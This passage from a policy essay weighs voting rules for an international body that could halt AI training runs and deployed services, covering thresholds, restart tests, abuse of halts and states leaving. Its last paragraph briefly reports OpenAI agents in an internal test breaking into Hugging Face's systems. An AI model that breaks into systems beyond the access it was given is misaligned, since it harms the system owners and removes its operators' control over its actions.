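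A pause also restrains only those who obey it. If it removes a 10 percent risk of disaster from a member's system but raises the risk from an outsider's system from 5 to 20 percent, it makes everyone less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that domestic rules that slow development can raise global risk if they take effect late, because the follower can then catch up with the leader when both have very capable systems.

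A pause default also rewards the kind of obstruction that left the WTO's appeals tribunal without members. The longer the pause lasts, the more the developer's home state may offer to end it.

That state can also leave. Bouton and colleagues note that groups often grant vetoes because some members would not join without them. A pause default takes away the veto that matters most to a leading AI power, the one over halting its own systems. Arms control has faced a similar problem. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the United States and Russia renewed a nuclear arms treaty for five years shortly before it would have expired. Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations.

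Voluntary groups face this problem even when they agree on the goal. Perez recounts how security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm from 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

### Short halts, long halts and restarts

Most of these objections apply to pauses that are long, that cover services people already use, or that one member can prolong. A halt body can avoid many of them by setting different rules for different decisions. For five members, the rules might be these:

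| Decision | Votes needed | If the votes fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Begin or resume a very large training run, or publish a powerful model's weights | 4, after published tests | It does not go ahead |
| Halt a deployed service for 7 days | 1 | The service keeps running |
| Prolong that halt by 90 days | 4 | The service resumes after the 7 days |
| Restart the service before the 90 days end | 4, after published tests | It stays off until they end |

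The defaults differ because pausing a new training run or a release of weights does less harm than pausing a deployed service, and a mistake is harder to undo. A new training run has no users yet, and nobody can recall published weights. A deployed service has users who would suffer from a long pause, and its operator can usually switch it off later. This answers the objection about existing users, but much less of the objection about forgone benefits, because a patient who needs a drug that only a new model could help to discover still has to wait for four votes.

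The one-member halt catches nearly every dangerous service if the members judge independently. It also stops 41 percent of the safe ones they review, but only for a week, so the average loss is about three days per safe service. Requiring two votes would reduce mistaken halts to 8 percent and miss about one dangerous service in 2,200. That rule seems better for services whose interruption could injure people, such as those hospitals use.

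A member could abuse this power by ordering a new halt every week. The founding text could limit each member to one halt per service per year unless that member presented new evidence. Even if all five members used their halts one after another, the service would be halted for at most 35 days. Perez recommends that emergency orders state their reasons, expire quickly unless the authority shows again that they are necessary, and allow prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, while the order stayed in force.

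Requiring four votes for the longer halt is harder to justify. If members vote according to their first judgment, 8.1 percent of dangerous services would resume after a week, compared with 0.86 percent if three votes were enough. If one service in ten is dangerous, four votes is the better threshold only if a mistaken pause does more harm than running a dangerous service. The reason to require four is to stop three states from shutting down a competitor's service for months. Three votes seem preferable unless most members have companies competing with the same market leader. Under either rule, allies can protect a dangerous service, much as France and Slovakia together removed names from the EU sanctions list that Slovakia could not remove alone.

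The members should agree on the tests for a restart when they order the halt, before anyone knows who will benefit from the result. Perez argues that the halt order should state the conditions for resumption and name who may certify that the developer has met them. Claude Fable 5 returned in roughly this way, after the government validated Anthropic's fix, although no statute required it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers several criteria for ending restrictions, including an absence of AI-related incidents and the creation of a global AI development project. An absence of incidents is weak evidence that a paused system is safe to resume, because a system rarely causes incidents while it is off. Tests of the repaired system would be more informative, especially if independent evaluators ran them.

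A member can still vote against restarting a system that has passed the published tests, just as the WTO remains deadlocked despite the legal duty to fill vacancies. A halt body could make passing count for more by requiring only three votes to restart a system that has passed, and still requiring four for one that has not. Under the three-vote threshold, an obstructive member would keep only 5.2 percent of safe systems halted if the other four judged honestly.

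Voting rules have less effect on outsiders and members who leave. The founding text could let three members suspend a limit on training when inspectors found that an outsider was close to overtaking them, which would reduce the fear of losing a race. But the limit would then depend on intelligence reports that a member eager to resume might exaggerate. Short halts give a state less reason to leave than indefinite ones, but a state that expects a lasting advantage from its next training run may leave anyway.

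Bostrom and colleagues discuss a related case in which five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, and the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the four might fairly exclude the fifth from the vote. In a halt body, the same rule would bar a state from voting on other countries' systems if it refused to accept votes on its own. Excluding a leading AI power would also leave its systems outside the agreement, so the threat of exclusion would work only if that state valued its vote.

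The division between training runs and deployed services also leaves out models that developers run internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test. The rules in the table would not have required approval for that test, and members could not have used the seven-day halt to stop it. A founding text would need to specify which default applies when a developer runs a powerful model internally, including whether a test counts as deployment.
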